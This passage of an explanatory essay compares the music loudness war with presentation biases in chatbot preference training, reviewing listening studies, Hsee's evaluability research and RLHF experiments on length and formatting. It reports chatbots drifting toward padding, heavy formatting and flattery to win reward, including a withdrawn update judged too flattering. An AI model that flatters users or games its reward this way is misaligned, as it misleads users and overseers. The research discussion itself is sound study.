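With answers this inconsistent, the experiment could easily have missed a mild preference for the originals, though probably not a strong one. Hjortkjær and Walther-Hansen acknowledge that the remasters probably differed in other ways, such as tonal balance, and some students may have known the originals, which could have biased them toward those versions. Even so, music students who listened closely to remasters with a bad reputation did not clearly object to them.

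For their master's thesis, *The Role of Compression in the Subjective Evaluation of Music Quality*, Borup and Zabbal (2014) played people music from four genres, uncompressed and at two levels of compression, with limiter thresholds of −12 and −24 dBFS. When the three versions were equally loud, people had trouble telling them apart. Borup and Zabbal concluded that people had been recognizing compression by the difference in loudness.

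Professionals do better. In *The Perception of Hyper-Compression by Mastering Engineers*, 20 mastering engineers took an ABX test, in which they heard two versions and then a third sample identical to one of them, and had to say which one it matched. On average, they could tell hypercompressed music apart in 17 of 24 conditions. Hypercompression therefore has effects that at least mastering engineers can hear, but an ABX test doesn't measure whether anyone minds them.

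In *Hyper-Compression in Music Production*, Taylor and Martens (2014) prepared seven levels of compression for each of five pieces in different genres, carefully matched the loudness, and asked people to pick the version they preferred. The choices differed between pieces, and age made a considerable difference too. Taylor and Martens speculate that people's experience with each genre also played a part. If they are right, the amount of compression people prefer depends on both the music and the listener.

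*Listener preferences for alternative dynamic-range-compressed audio configurations* (Campbell, Paterson and van der Linde, 2017) reports the largest experiment, which is also the easiest to misread. Its 130 participants had an average age of 22. The experiment used 13 versions of one 10-second recording of a five-piece pop band, which none of the participants would have known. Each person compared one assigned version with all 13, including itself, which gave 1,690 choices. Each session took less than five minutes.

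One version was uncompressed. The other 12 varied in three ways:

- The processor was either a compressor or a limiter. The compressor let a sound that was 1.8 dB over the threshold come out 1 dB over it, while the limiter did the same to a sound that was 10 dB over.
- The amount was moderate or heavy. In the moderate versions, 8% of the signal exceeded the threshold, and in the heavy ones 25% did.
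- The processing applied to each instrument separately, to groups of instruments, or to the finished mix.

Campbell and colleagues matched the versions by average energy. The matched versions were also nearly identical in LUFS loudness, so the choice of matching method probably mattered less than in Croghan's experiment.

Heavy compression of the separate instruments did best, and heavy limiting of the finished mix did worst. Only these two versions differed clearly from chance after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. People chose the uncompressed version and each of the moderate versions about as often as expected by chance. These counts don't support Campbell and colleagues' conclusion, repeated in the paper's abstract, that listeners prefer moderate compression to none.

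The experiment suggests that it matters where an engineer applies the processing. If a limiter works on the whole mix, a loud drum hit makes it turn down the singer too, which doesn't happen when the drums are compressed separately. Loud masters usually depend on limiting the whole mix, so people least liked the version closest to loudness-war practice. But the experiment used one excerpt from one band, with the same very fast settings throughout, and an engineer would have adjusted the limiter to suit the music.

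### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the amount of compression. Croghan's listeners were indifferent to mild limiting and disliked heavy limiting, so two experiments that used different amounts could correctly reach opposite conclusions. The type of compression matters too. In the experiment by Campbell and colleagues, listeners preferred "heavy compression" when it meant gently compressing each instrument, but not when it meant limiting the finished mix.

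Croghan's listeners turned against compression sooner in the Mozart than in the rock, perhaps because orchestral music depends more on contrast, or because they were used to hearing rock compressed. Croghan later tested 18 hearing-aid users aged 49 to 87 with the same two excerpts and again found that limiting harmed the Mozart but not the rock. Those listeners heard the music through simulated hearing aids, which add their own compression, so the results don't apply directly to other people.

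A listener's surroundings may affect preference as much as the music does. Ronan and colleagues discuss a 1986 experiment by Wagenaars in which people preferred compressed music only when there was background noise, probably because traffic or engine noise covers the quiet passages of an uncompressed recording. Nearly everyone in the experiments above listened attentively to short clips, often in a quiet room. Compression helps least in those conditions, and a test in a car might have given the opposite result.

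Wagenaars's listeners had also not grown up with hypercompressed music. In a companion paper, Ronan, Sazdov and Ward (2014), in *Factors Influencing Listener Preference for Dynamic Range Compression*, examine the role of long-term memory. Their idea is that people judge a recording against their memory of how recordings usually sound, so someone who owns mostly compressed music may hear an uncompressed master as the odd one out. It is plausible, but the evidence from related cases is mixed. Berger, for example, found that students' preference for the sound of MP3s grew from year to year. Olive, in a small study of school and college students, found that they preferred CD quality. Vickers had quoted Berger in the 2010 paper and later listed Olive's study among those that contradict the idea. (MP3s involve file compression, so neither result is about loudness anyway.)

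Finally, the methods differed in sensitivity. Croghan's listeners spent hours comparing two excerpts, while Hjortkjær and Walther-Hansen's students heard each of fifteen pairs twice. People who hear the same 13 seconds repeatedly can learn to notice small faults they would miss when playing a song for pleasure, so the most sensitive test is not necessarily the most relevant to ordinary listening.

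Taken together, the matched tests suggest that heavy limiting of a full mix probably makes music sound slightly worse to most people in a quiet room. When the limiting is moderate, many of them can hardly tell. The tests give little support to the idea that people love heavily compressed music for its own sake, or that they can't stand it.

### When the music itself is different

In all of these experiments, listeners compared versions of the same recording. People rarely do this outside a laboratory or mastering studio. They choose between songs, or between radio stations playing different songs.

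Maempel and Gawlik (2009), in *The Influence of Sound Processing on Listeners' Program Choice in Radio Broadcasting*, tested both situations. Radio stations process everything they broadcast to give it a particular sound, usually a loud one, and many people in the industry assume that this attracts listeners. Maempel and Gawlik noted that nobody had properly tested this assumption under realistic conditions. In their main experiment, people chose one of six audio samples that differed in both content and processing, much as they might choose a station. The processing had only a marginal and statistically insignificant effect on their choices.

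Maempel and Gawlik ran a second experiment in which listeners could directly compare different processing of the same content, and this time they had distinct preferences. According to Croghan, this research shows that people prefer louder music when everything else is equal. Listeners could clearly hear the processing and cared about it, but other things mattered more when they were also choosing between different programmes.

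The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that there is none, and a station with a million listeners might care about an effect too small to show up in an experiment. The experiment also covers a single choice, so it can't show whether processing affects how long people stay with a station. Too much loudness may even drive listeners away. In a test by NPR Labs, the research arm of the American public radio network, listeners heard changes in volume and said how they would react. Radio World's *NPR Labs Studies Streaming Loudness* reports that beyond a shift of about 4 dB, they quickly went from doing nothing to saying they would turn the radio off if it kept happening.

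Even so, the pattern helps to explain why people in the industry were convinced that loud mastering worked, though it does not seem to have sold many records. They had good reason to think so, because they kept comparing masters of the same song, and loudness does help in that comparison. The singer and the tune are the same in both masters, so a producer has only the sound to judge. A record buyer choosing between different songs also considers many other things.

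The same reasoning applies to chatbots, although two chatbot answers are rarely as similar as two masters of one song. A judge who compares two answers to the same request is more like the producer than the record buyer, especially if both answers are correct and say much the same thing. Length or formatting could then decide the vote. If one answer is wrong and the judge notices, presentation should matter less, as it did when Maempel and Gawlik's listeners had different programmes to choose from. A person deciding which chatbot to pay for has even more information, so a feature could help answers win a large share of close votes but have little effect on which product people use.

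The size of a presentation effect is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the answers were. A bias measured on pairs with identical content is real, but it is an upper estimate of the feature's effect when the content varies. Even a small effect can matter in training, though, because optimisation can amplify it.

### Does compressed music wear people out?

Compression might affect more than which short clip listeners prefer. Croghan cites an experiment by Bhatara and colleagues (2011) in which people found piano performances less emotional after the researchers had reduced the variation in loudness. Ronan and colleagues describe another in which Dean and colleagues reversed the pattern of loud and quiet in several recordings, and the excitement that listeners perceived changed with it. Both results suggest that contrast in loudness contributes to the feeling of a performance. They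 apply less directly to loud pop masters, because limiting mostly flattens brief peaks, and Deruty's measurements showed that the contrast between passages had persisted.

The more common complaint is that compressed music is tiring. Critics say the ear gets no rest, either because the loudness hardly varies or because the compressor keeps making very fast adjustments. Listeners also complain of fatigue. Mastering engineers' reports of fatigue deserve some weight because they work with compressed music all day and can hear effects that students miss. But they also play music for far longer than most people, often at high volume, and many of them already believed that compression was harmful, so their tiredness may be real but have another cause.

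Borup and Zabbal considered listening fatigue one of the two main questions about the loudness war, but left it out of their thesis because it is difficult to measure. Anyone gets tired of listening eventually, and the volume, the music and the boredom of a laboratory may all contribute. Asking people whether they feel tired also reveals what the experiment is about.

A better test would play the same albums at the same loudness to two groups, using heavily compressed masters for only one of them, and record over several weeks how long people listened before they stopped. None of the studies above did anything like this. Croghan's listeners spent six hours on the task, but they kept switching between versions, so any fatigue could not be traced to one version. Campbell and colleagues kept their test short to avoid tiring people.

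Croghan mentions a speech study by Stone and colleagues (2009), which found that as compression increased, people with normal hearing had to make more mental effort to follow one of two competing voices. If compressed music also takes more effort to follow, it could be more tiring over an evening. But following one of two voices is a demanding task, and most people don't listen to pop songs that way.

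In *Overcompressed Sound, a New Auditory Risk* (2023), dos Santos, Hugonnet and Avan played Adele's song "I Miss You" to guinea pigs on repeat for four hours. Fourteen animals heard the original and eleven heard a heavily compressed version at the same average level, 102 dBA, the French legal limit for concert halls. Six others heard no music. The researchers then tested a reflex in which a small muscle in the middle ear tightens in response to loud sound, probably to protect the inner ear.

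Right after the music, the reflex had fallen to about 40% of its normal strength in both groups. The animals that had heard the original recovered almost completely within a day. In the other group, the reflex was still at about 40% a day later and had hardly improved after a week. The tests detected no lasting damage to the inner ear from either version.

This is a large difference, and extra sound energy can't explain it because the average levels were equal. The researchers suggest that the nerve cells need brief pauses to recover, and that compression fills those pauses in. The result also counts against Vickers's later suggestion that flattening the peaks might protect people's hearing. But it concerns one song at the volume of a loud concert, and dos Santos and colleagues say they don't yet know whether the effect occurs at lower levels. They call the weakened reflex "fatigue", though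 they question whether the word still fits after a week. Fatigue in this sense is different from getting bored or wanting to turn the music off.

The claim that compressed music becomes tiring with repeated listening rests almost entirely on testimony. The listening experiments have tested whether people like compression in clips of 10 to 15 seconds, and researchers have shown a worrying effect on one reflex in animals. They have not shown whether people who listen repeatedly to a heavily compressed album tire of it sooner than they would of a more dynamic master.

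The closest thing to a long study is about frequency range rather than compression, and its result is awkward for the critics. Campbell and colleagues describe an experiment from the 1950s in which Kirk tested 210 college students over six or seven weeks. At first, the students preferred recordings without the lowest and highest frequencies to full-range ones, perhaps because they were used to AM radio. Kirk then split them into two groups. One group heard full-range recordings in thirteen 40-minute sessions and afterwards chose them more often. The other heard recordings with a very narrow range and came to prefer those. Repeated listening seems to have made both groups like what they had been hearing more. If compression works the same way, people may get used to it, including those who would have been happier with something else.

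## Choosing side by side and judging alone

The people who picked loud masters compared versions side by side and decided quickly. Judges of chatbot answers usually do the same. If comparison causes the problem, developers could show judges one answer at a time. If haste causes it, that change won't help much, because someone who rates a single answer after twenty seconds is still relying on a first impression.

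### The dictionary with the torn cover

Psychologists have studied the first possibility since the 1990s, mostly with consumer goods. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and said how much they would pay for each, which Hsee calls joint evaluation. The others saw and priced only one, which is separate evaluation.

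Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, reports that students who saw both dictionaries offered an average of $27 for the larger one and $19 for the tidy one. Those who saw only one offered an average of $20 for the larger one and $24 for the tidy one. The $4 gap between the separate groups could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal between the two ways of judging almost certainly isn't (p < 0.001).

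Hsee argues that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. Students who saw only one dictionary therefore relied on the cover, while those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries.

If this explanation is right, telling people what counts as a good value should remove the reversal. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, describe a test with 202 students and two CD players. One held five discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. All the students learned that less distortion means better sound. Half also learned that most players fall between 0.002% and 0.012%. The average offers were as follows:

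| Information about distortion | Player | Seen side by side | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No range given | 5 discs, cleaner sound | $228 | $212 |
| No range given | 20 discs, more distortion | $204 | $256 |
| Range given | 5 discs, cleaner sound | $222 | $222 |
| Range given | 20 discs, more distortion | $186 | $177 |

Students who saw one player without the range paid for disc capacity, which they understood. Those who were given the range valued the cleaner sound about as highly as the students who compared the players did.

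These results count against the view that side-by-side voting causes shallow judgments. The dictionary with more entries is probably the better buy for someone who wants to look things up, but students who saw only one dictionary went by appearance. Hsee (1998) found more cases like this. In one, people shown only a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware valued it more than people shown only a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones, even though the larger set included the same 24. The preference reversed when people saw both sets.

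This fault in separate judgment has also replicated fairly well. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, a 2025 SIPS conference talk, reports a replication of three of the 1998 studies with 403 people. The effect of judging each option alone appeared in all three, at sizes from 0.32 to 0.99 standard deviations. Support was weaker for the unsurprising finding that people who see both options prefer the one with more.

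Comparison could help judges of chatbot answers in the same way. Someone who reads a single answer may not notice that it gives the wrong dose of a medicine. If a second answer gives a different dose, the judge knows that at least one is wrong. A judge may also notice a missing step or exception only when another answer includes it.

### Differences that fade in use

In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that comparison can mislead people, who usually choose between several options but then live with just one. While comparing, they notice small differences and expect them to matter. Afterwards they have nothing to compare with, and many of those differences have little effect on how they feel. Hsee and Zhang call this mistaken expectation distinction bias.

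In their first experiment, 249 students imagined having written a book of poems and trying to sell it on campus. One group considered four sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them. Four other groups each considered a single figure. The scale ran from 1 to 9:

| Copies sold | Happiness when comparing all four | Happiness when considering one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
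| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw all four figures expected to be much happier with 240 sales than with 80. Students who saw one figure were about equally happy with any number of sales above zero. Selling nothing felt bad either way. Hsee and Zhang conclude that comparison exaggerates differences of degree, such as 80 versus 240 sales, but not differences between something good and something bad.

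Another of their experiments tested whether this leads to choices that people enjoy less. Some students in China chose between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure. Other students received one of the options without knowing about the other, and those who wrote about a success were far happier (2.41 against −0.71, on a scale from −4 to 4). The size of the chocolate did not significantly affect how much they enjoyed it.

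Hsee and Zhang report the same pattern with sound. One option paired a steady 72 dB noise with a picture of an ugly adult, and the other paired the same kind of noise at 78 dB with a picture of a cute baby. People who compared samples chose the quieter noise, but among people who experienced only one option, those who got the louder noise and the baby were happier. A 6 dB difference is easy to hear when switching between two sounds, but it evidently mattered less to people who heard only one.

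But the evidence for distinction bias is mixed. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the 2004 experiments with 824 people recruited online. They reproduced the poem-book result. In the other experiment, people did a real task with lists of 10 or 25 pleasant or unpleasant words, and this time those who compared the tasks did not consistently exaggerate the difference. So the effect is well supported for imagined outcomes but less so for real ones. Anvari and colleagues did not repeat the chocolate experiment, which is the closest to the charge against chatbots.

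If distinction bias applies to chatbots, it should affect features that differ by degree. An answer might win a side-by-side comparison because it has four headings instead of two, or a slightly warmer opening, but a user who sees only that answer might not notice the difference. A correct answer should keep its advantage over a wrong one, provided the user finds out whether the answer they saw is correct.

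But distinction bias by itself predicts only that the advantage of a showy answer will fade. The loudness-war charge also includes a delayed harm, which a feature that goes unnoticed does not cause. The students with the larger chocolate were worse off because they had accepted an unpleasant task to get it. Similarly, extra length would have to harm the user in some way, such as by taking longer to read or making a key sentence harder to find. Hsee and Zhang describe a man who compared two pairs of loudspeakers in a shop and bought the ugly pair because it sounded slightly better. At home he couldn't stand the sight of them and moved them to the basement. He would have had no reason to regret his choice if the two pairs had looked the same.

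### New Coke

New Coke is a well-known example of a quick comparison that went wrong. In 1975 Pepsi began the Pepsi Challenge, a campaign in which people sipped two unlabelled colas and said which they preferred. Pepsi often won. In April 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its formula with a sweeter one that had beaten both Pepsi and the old Coke in the company's own blind tests. Customers protested, and in July the company brought back the original, which it sold alongside New Coke for years.

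A popular explanation is that sweetness that is pleasant in a sip becomes cloying over a whole can. If so, this closely parallels the loudness war, since the quality that wins the test later spoils the product. The rival explanation is that many customers were attached to the old brand and resented losing it. A blind test couldn't reveal this because the tasters didn't know which drink was which.

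We can't tell from the events of 1985 which of these explanations is right. When the new Coke went from taste tests to shops, people went from sips to cans, but they also learned what they were drinking and that the old Coke was gone. Some of the anger probably had nothing to do with the taste. The speed of the reversal doesn't settle the question either, because a few weeks is long enough to tire of a drink or to organise a protest.

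A proper test of the first explanation would send people home with several weeks' supply of one unlabelled cola and compare their ratings at the start and the end. If the sweeter cola got higher ratings at first but lower ratings by the end, sweetness would be to blame. This effect would depend on repetition, so it would differ from distinction bias, which predicts that people drinking one cola at home would hardly notice a small difference in sweetness. Repetition can also make people like something more, as it did with Kirk's students, who came to prefer whichever kind of sound they had heard for weeks.

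### Ratings and votes from people

Developers who distrust pairwise votes can ask people to rate answers instead. This does not require showing one answer at a time, since a judge can rate two answers separately while looking at both. Hsee distinguishes the response scale from whether people see the options together or apart, and the dictionary experiment changed only the second.

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct comparison of ratings and votes. It changed only the form of the judgment, since human judges saw a request and two answers in both cases. They rated each answer from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie.

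The two kinds of judgment mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the preference. But the preferences were more fine-grained. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, judges still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The study doesn't show whether this extra detail is valuable. Two answers can both deserve a 3 while one is a little clearer, but judges could also be picking up a distinction that no user would notice in a single answer.

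Training on preferences doesn't seem to produce a much worse reward model than training on ratings, at least when the judges can see both answers. On RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs of a better and a worse answer, the best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0 and the best trained only on preferences scored 92.7. Training on ratings first and then on preferences raised the score to 93.7. Since RewardBench itself consists of choosing between two answers, it cannot show whether either kind of data leads to a chatbot that people prefer to use over time.

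Votes have several advantages over ratings. People use rating scales differently, so one judge's 3 may be another's 4. A harsh judge who takes a point off every answer still puts them in the same order, so a vote is unaffected. Ratings can also drift during a long session as the judge's standards change. And choosing between two answers is often quicker than deciding how good one of them is.

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested some of these advantages in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, a study they wrote in 2022. They assigned each of 360 people to one of six ways of giving feedback. Half the participants guided a program that summarized news articles, and the other half guided one that adjusted the colours of photos. After each round of feedback the program produced a new result, until the person was satisfied or had completed 20 rounds.

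People who chose between two results spent less time on each result and needed fewer rounds than people who rated one result at a time. For the summaries, the people who chose were also somewhat more satisfied at the end (64 against 57 out of 100), but with 30 people in each group the difference was not statistically significant. The programs learned from ratings and choices by different methods, which may explain part of the difference in rounds. Ou and colleagues recommend a third approach, having people rank several results at once and show how far apart the results are.

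The evidence that votes are more consistent is less clear. In the NVIDIA data, judges' agreement on the preferences was only moderate at first, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.84 after Wang and colleagues removed outlying votes and the most disputed tenth of the pairs, and to 0.88 after they removed the pairs with no clear winner, which were 22% of the total. That is higher than the 0.79 for the helpfulness ratings, but dropping close calls makes any set of judges look more consistent.

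People can also vote in circles, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula can't represent this, because it gives each response a single score, and A can't score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The model has to treat at least one of the votes as a mistake.

### Judging by models

When a model does the judging, the arguments from psychology don't automatically apply, because a model doesn't get impatient and its training data determines how it interprets a rating scale. But it can have other weaknesses, such as sensitivity to the order of the answers, which can't affect a judge that sees one answer at a time. The order had a small effect on NVIDIA's human judges, who preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which the effect on GPT-4 and Claude was much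 larger, changing between 25% and 75% of verdicts.

Wang and colleagues also used their data to train models that read both answers and name the better one. The best scored 90.0 on RewardBench, about three points below the models that score each answer separately. They suspect that the paired task is harder because the model must in effect assess both answers and then compare them. They warn that their dataset was small, and the models date from 2024. The test doesn't isolate length or formatting, so we can't tell from it which type of judge these features sway more easily.

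An ordinary reward model scores each answer separately, but comparison still affects its scores because it is trained on people's choices between two answers shown together. If those people overrated headings because they could see an answer without them, the reward model will overrate headings even when it scores an answer on its own.

The same problem can persist in training methods that don't require pairs. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* that people often say they like something without comparing it with anything else, and that a chatbot in use has to answer with no alternative beside its answer. Their method compares each answer labeled good or bad with a learned reference point instead of with another answer. But in their experiments, those labels still came from comparing four answers to the same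 request, with one counted as the winner and the other three as losers.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

The pairwise format has one weakness that ratings don't share. A plain vote records which answer won but not by how much, so the reward model has to infer the size of the difference from how often judges agree. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds of winning:

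r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the share of votes for answer A. Suppose nine out of ten judges slightly prefer a neatly formatted answer to a plain one with the same content. The gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. In another pair, one answer corrects a serious mistake that is hard to spot, so only six out of ten judges vote for that answer. That gap is about 0.4. A reward model trained on these votes gives the formatting more than five times as much weight as the correction, though every judge who noticed the mistake may have cared about it far more than about formatting.

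Distinction bias could cause serious problems here. When people see two answers together, nearly all of them notice small differences in presentation, and their near-unanimous votes produce a large gap in the scores. Training then pushes the chatbot towards whichever feature produces the larger gap.

NVIDIA's data suggest that the missing information matters. About a third of the pairs had an overall verdict of "slightly better". A reward model trained without the strength of the preferences scored 91.5 on RewardBench. Giving "much better" verdicts three times the weight of "slightly better" ones in training raised the score to 92.7. The gain is modest, and the judges still rated how large the difference seemed side by side, which may not match how large it would seem in use.

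Showing judges one answer at a time might make extra length and formatting less appealing, since judges would have no plainer answer to compare with. It probably wouldn't make flattery less appealing. Most people can tell that praise is pleasant without comparing answers, so by Hsee's reasoning it could count for even more when they judge an answer alone, particularly if they can't easily check the facts. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a chatbot update for being too flattering. The update had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, which people give to one answer at a time.

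## Longer answers and heavier formatting in preference-trained models

A reward model can exaggerate a slight preference that nearly all judges share. Training a chatbot against that reward model can then exaggerate the preference again, and in a simple case we can calculate by how much.

### From 60% of votes to 98% of answers

The training target is the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. For any fixed set of scores, one chatbot does best on this target, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) builds its method on the formula for it:

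π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y, and π*(y) is the probability that the best chatbot gives it. The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling so that the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Training multiplies the reference model's probability of giving each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score.

Suppose the reference model answers a question at length half the time and briefly the other half, with the same content. Let q be the share of long answers before training and p the share afterwards. Raising p gains reward in proportion to the difference between the two scores, but it also adds to the penalty, at a rate of β × [ln(p/(1−p)) − ln(q/(1−q))]. At the best value of p the gain and the extra penalty are equal, which gives

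p/(1−p) = q/(1−q) × exp((r_long − r_short) / β)

If judges choose the long answer 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or ln 1.5, about 0.41. Since q is one half, the odds of a long answer after training are 1.5 to the power 1/β. The table also shows the results for a weaker and a stronger preference:

| Votes for the long answer | Long answers at β = 1 | Long answers at β = 0.1 | Long answers at β = 0.05 |
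|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

When the penalty weight β is 1, the chatbot reproduces the judges' split exactly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that with no penalty, the chatbot would give only the more popular answer, even if the votes were 51 to 49. They stress that this happens even when the reward model represents the judges perfectly. Some developers skip the training and have the chatbot write several answers, then keep the one with the highest score. If half of the chatbot's answers are long and every long answer scores even slightly above every short one, choosing the best of eight yields a long answer 99.6% of the time.

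Giving the long answer almost every time may be reasonable. If 60% of judges prefer long answers, a chatbot that always gives them will match a randomly chosen judge's preference 60% of the time, compared with half the time for one that gives long and short answers equally often. But the 40% who prefer short answers used to get one half the time and now get one about 2% of the time. And if the majority prefers long answers only because of distinction bias, which makes differences seem more important when options are compared side by side, then users have lost short answers to a preference that nobody has in ordinary use.

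The calculation assumes that judges' votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that the reward model has learned their split exactly, and that training reaches the best solution. It also assumes that the 60% applies to each request. If the votes average 60% because people want long answers to some questions and short answers to others, a good reward model can learn the difference, and training will produce a mixture of long and short answers.

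Real training may stop well short of these figures. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning method in RLHF, only approximate the best solution. Developers can also stop early, which Xiao and colleagues believe OpenAI has done. The result also depends on the reference model. If only 10% of its answers are long, the share of long answers at β = 0.1 rises to 87% instead of 98%, and if none are, it stays at zero. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), models do not always collapse onto one kind of answer, and some turn out more varied than they should be.

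Long answers also usually differ from short ones in content, so some score well and others badly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a rule that it applies to flattery but that holds for any trait, including length. For a given request, the ideal solution makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the reference model's answers. If training is weak, this means that answers with the trait score higher on average. If training is strong, the few highest scores largely determine the correlation. Padding could therefore become rarer under weak training and more common under strong training if most padded answers score badly but a few score extremely well.

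### Length in the experiments of 2023

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters, small for the time, on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human votes on answers to general questions, Stack contains upvotes from a technical question-and-answer site, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences. The table gives lengths in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write.

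| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Average length before and after RLHF | Reward gain left at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

For the last column, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the scores before and after training within each group. In WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained, but the new answers were so much longer that few had an old answer of similar length. When the researchers tripled the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the lengths overlapped more. The total gain was smaller, and 15% of it remained within the groups.

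Tripling the penalty also provides a rough check on the formula. It cut the average answer length after training on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 120, as expected, but made almost no difference on Stack or RLCD. The Stack answers were already close to the experiment's maximum length, which may explain why they barely changed, but doesn't explain the RLCD result.

The reward models were much more biased toward length than the votes. Longer answers won only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, yet Singhal and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.72 between length and reward among eight answers to the same question. The reward model had trouble learning most of the training pairs and predicted the winner only 61.5% of the time. Where it was confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer, including when that answer had lost. It seems to have relied on length because length was easy to detect.

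Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a score based only on length, which was highest at a target of between 120 and 250 tokens. They also tried simply picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model. The table shows how often each method beat the starting model:

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
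| RLHF with a reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. The data-curation company DatologyAI overstates this result in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) when it concludes that length "is most of what RLHF does in the helpfulness setting". On WebGPT, the model trained for length averaged only 118 tokens, against 100 for the starting model. The longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens and still lost slightly more often than they won, so the length reward must have changed something else that the judges liked. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, which the reference model would rarely write, so the model gained length by writing more descriptive answers.

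The judges in this last test were also simulated with OpenAI's models, which may have had a length bias of their own. The experiment is good evidence that the reward models of 2023 contributed little beyond a crude rule about length, but it doesn't show that people preferred the results.

### Bold type and lists

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because one can remove bold type from an answer without changing a word. For each of several features, Zhang and colleagues collected 200 answers that contained it, removed it, and asked judge models to choose between the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the feature 89.5% of the time for bold type, 87% for emoji and 76% for lists.

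Other judge models varied widely. One open model chose the emoji version in 15% of pairs and another in 97%. People shared only some of GPT-4's preferences. In the Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, people tended to prefer bold type, lists and exclamation marks, though usually less strongly than GPT-4 did, and showed no preference for emoji or links. These votes compared ordinary pairs of answers, which differed in content as well as style.

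A reward model can learn such a bias from very little data. Zhang and colleagues built a training set of 71,600 pairs with no bold type or lists. A reward model trained on it preferred lists 51% of the time, which is practically neutral, and bold type 57.5% of the time. They then added pairs in which the formatted version won. With about 100 list pairs, or 0.14% of the data, the preference for lists rose to 71.5%, and with about 500 it reached 77.5%. The same share of bold pairs raised the preference for bold type to 88%. The added pairs were unusually clear examples because the two answers differed only in formatting. Ordinary votes are noisier, so a model would probably need more of them to learn the same bias.

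Next, the researchers used the reward models to train chatbots. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already used bold type and lists often, and DPO made it use them more with every reward model, including the one with no deliberately added bias, which barely preferred lists when the content was equal. The answers it scored higher may have contained lists for another reason, such as covering more points.

Formatting increased more in "online" training, where the chatbot keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score. After one round with 20,000 prompts, it was about as prone to formatting as a chatbot trained offline on 60,000, and later rounds strengthened the tendency. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is easier to gain reward by adding formatting than by improving the content.

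Another possible reason, suggested by the formula, is that each round of the online DPO runs used the latest chatbot as the reference model, so the penalty did not apply to changes made in earlier rounds. If every round reached its best solution with the same reward, three rounds at β = 0.1 would have the same effect as one round at β = 0.033.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. Deleting every pair that contained bold type or lists removed 57% of the data and made the reward model noticeably worse. They got better results by training a reward model to predict the votes from two scores together, with one score capturing the link with formatting, and then judging answers by the other score. This reduced the preference for bold type from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy on a version of RewardBench from which they had removed pairs that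 differed in formatting.

A score near 50% means that the reward model ignores formatting, which is the right goal only if readers don't care about it. If people find lists easier to read, a neutral reward model predicts their preferences less accurately. Researchers need human judgments on the same controlled pairs to find out whether readers care about formatting.

### What people like and what reward models add

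Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected such judgments for five features. Their examples for a question about the health benefits of exercise show what they changed:

| Feature | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
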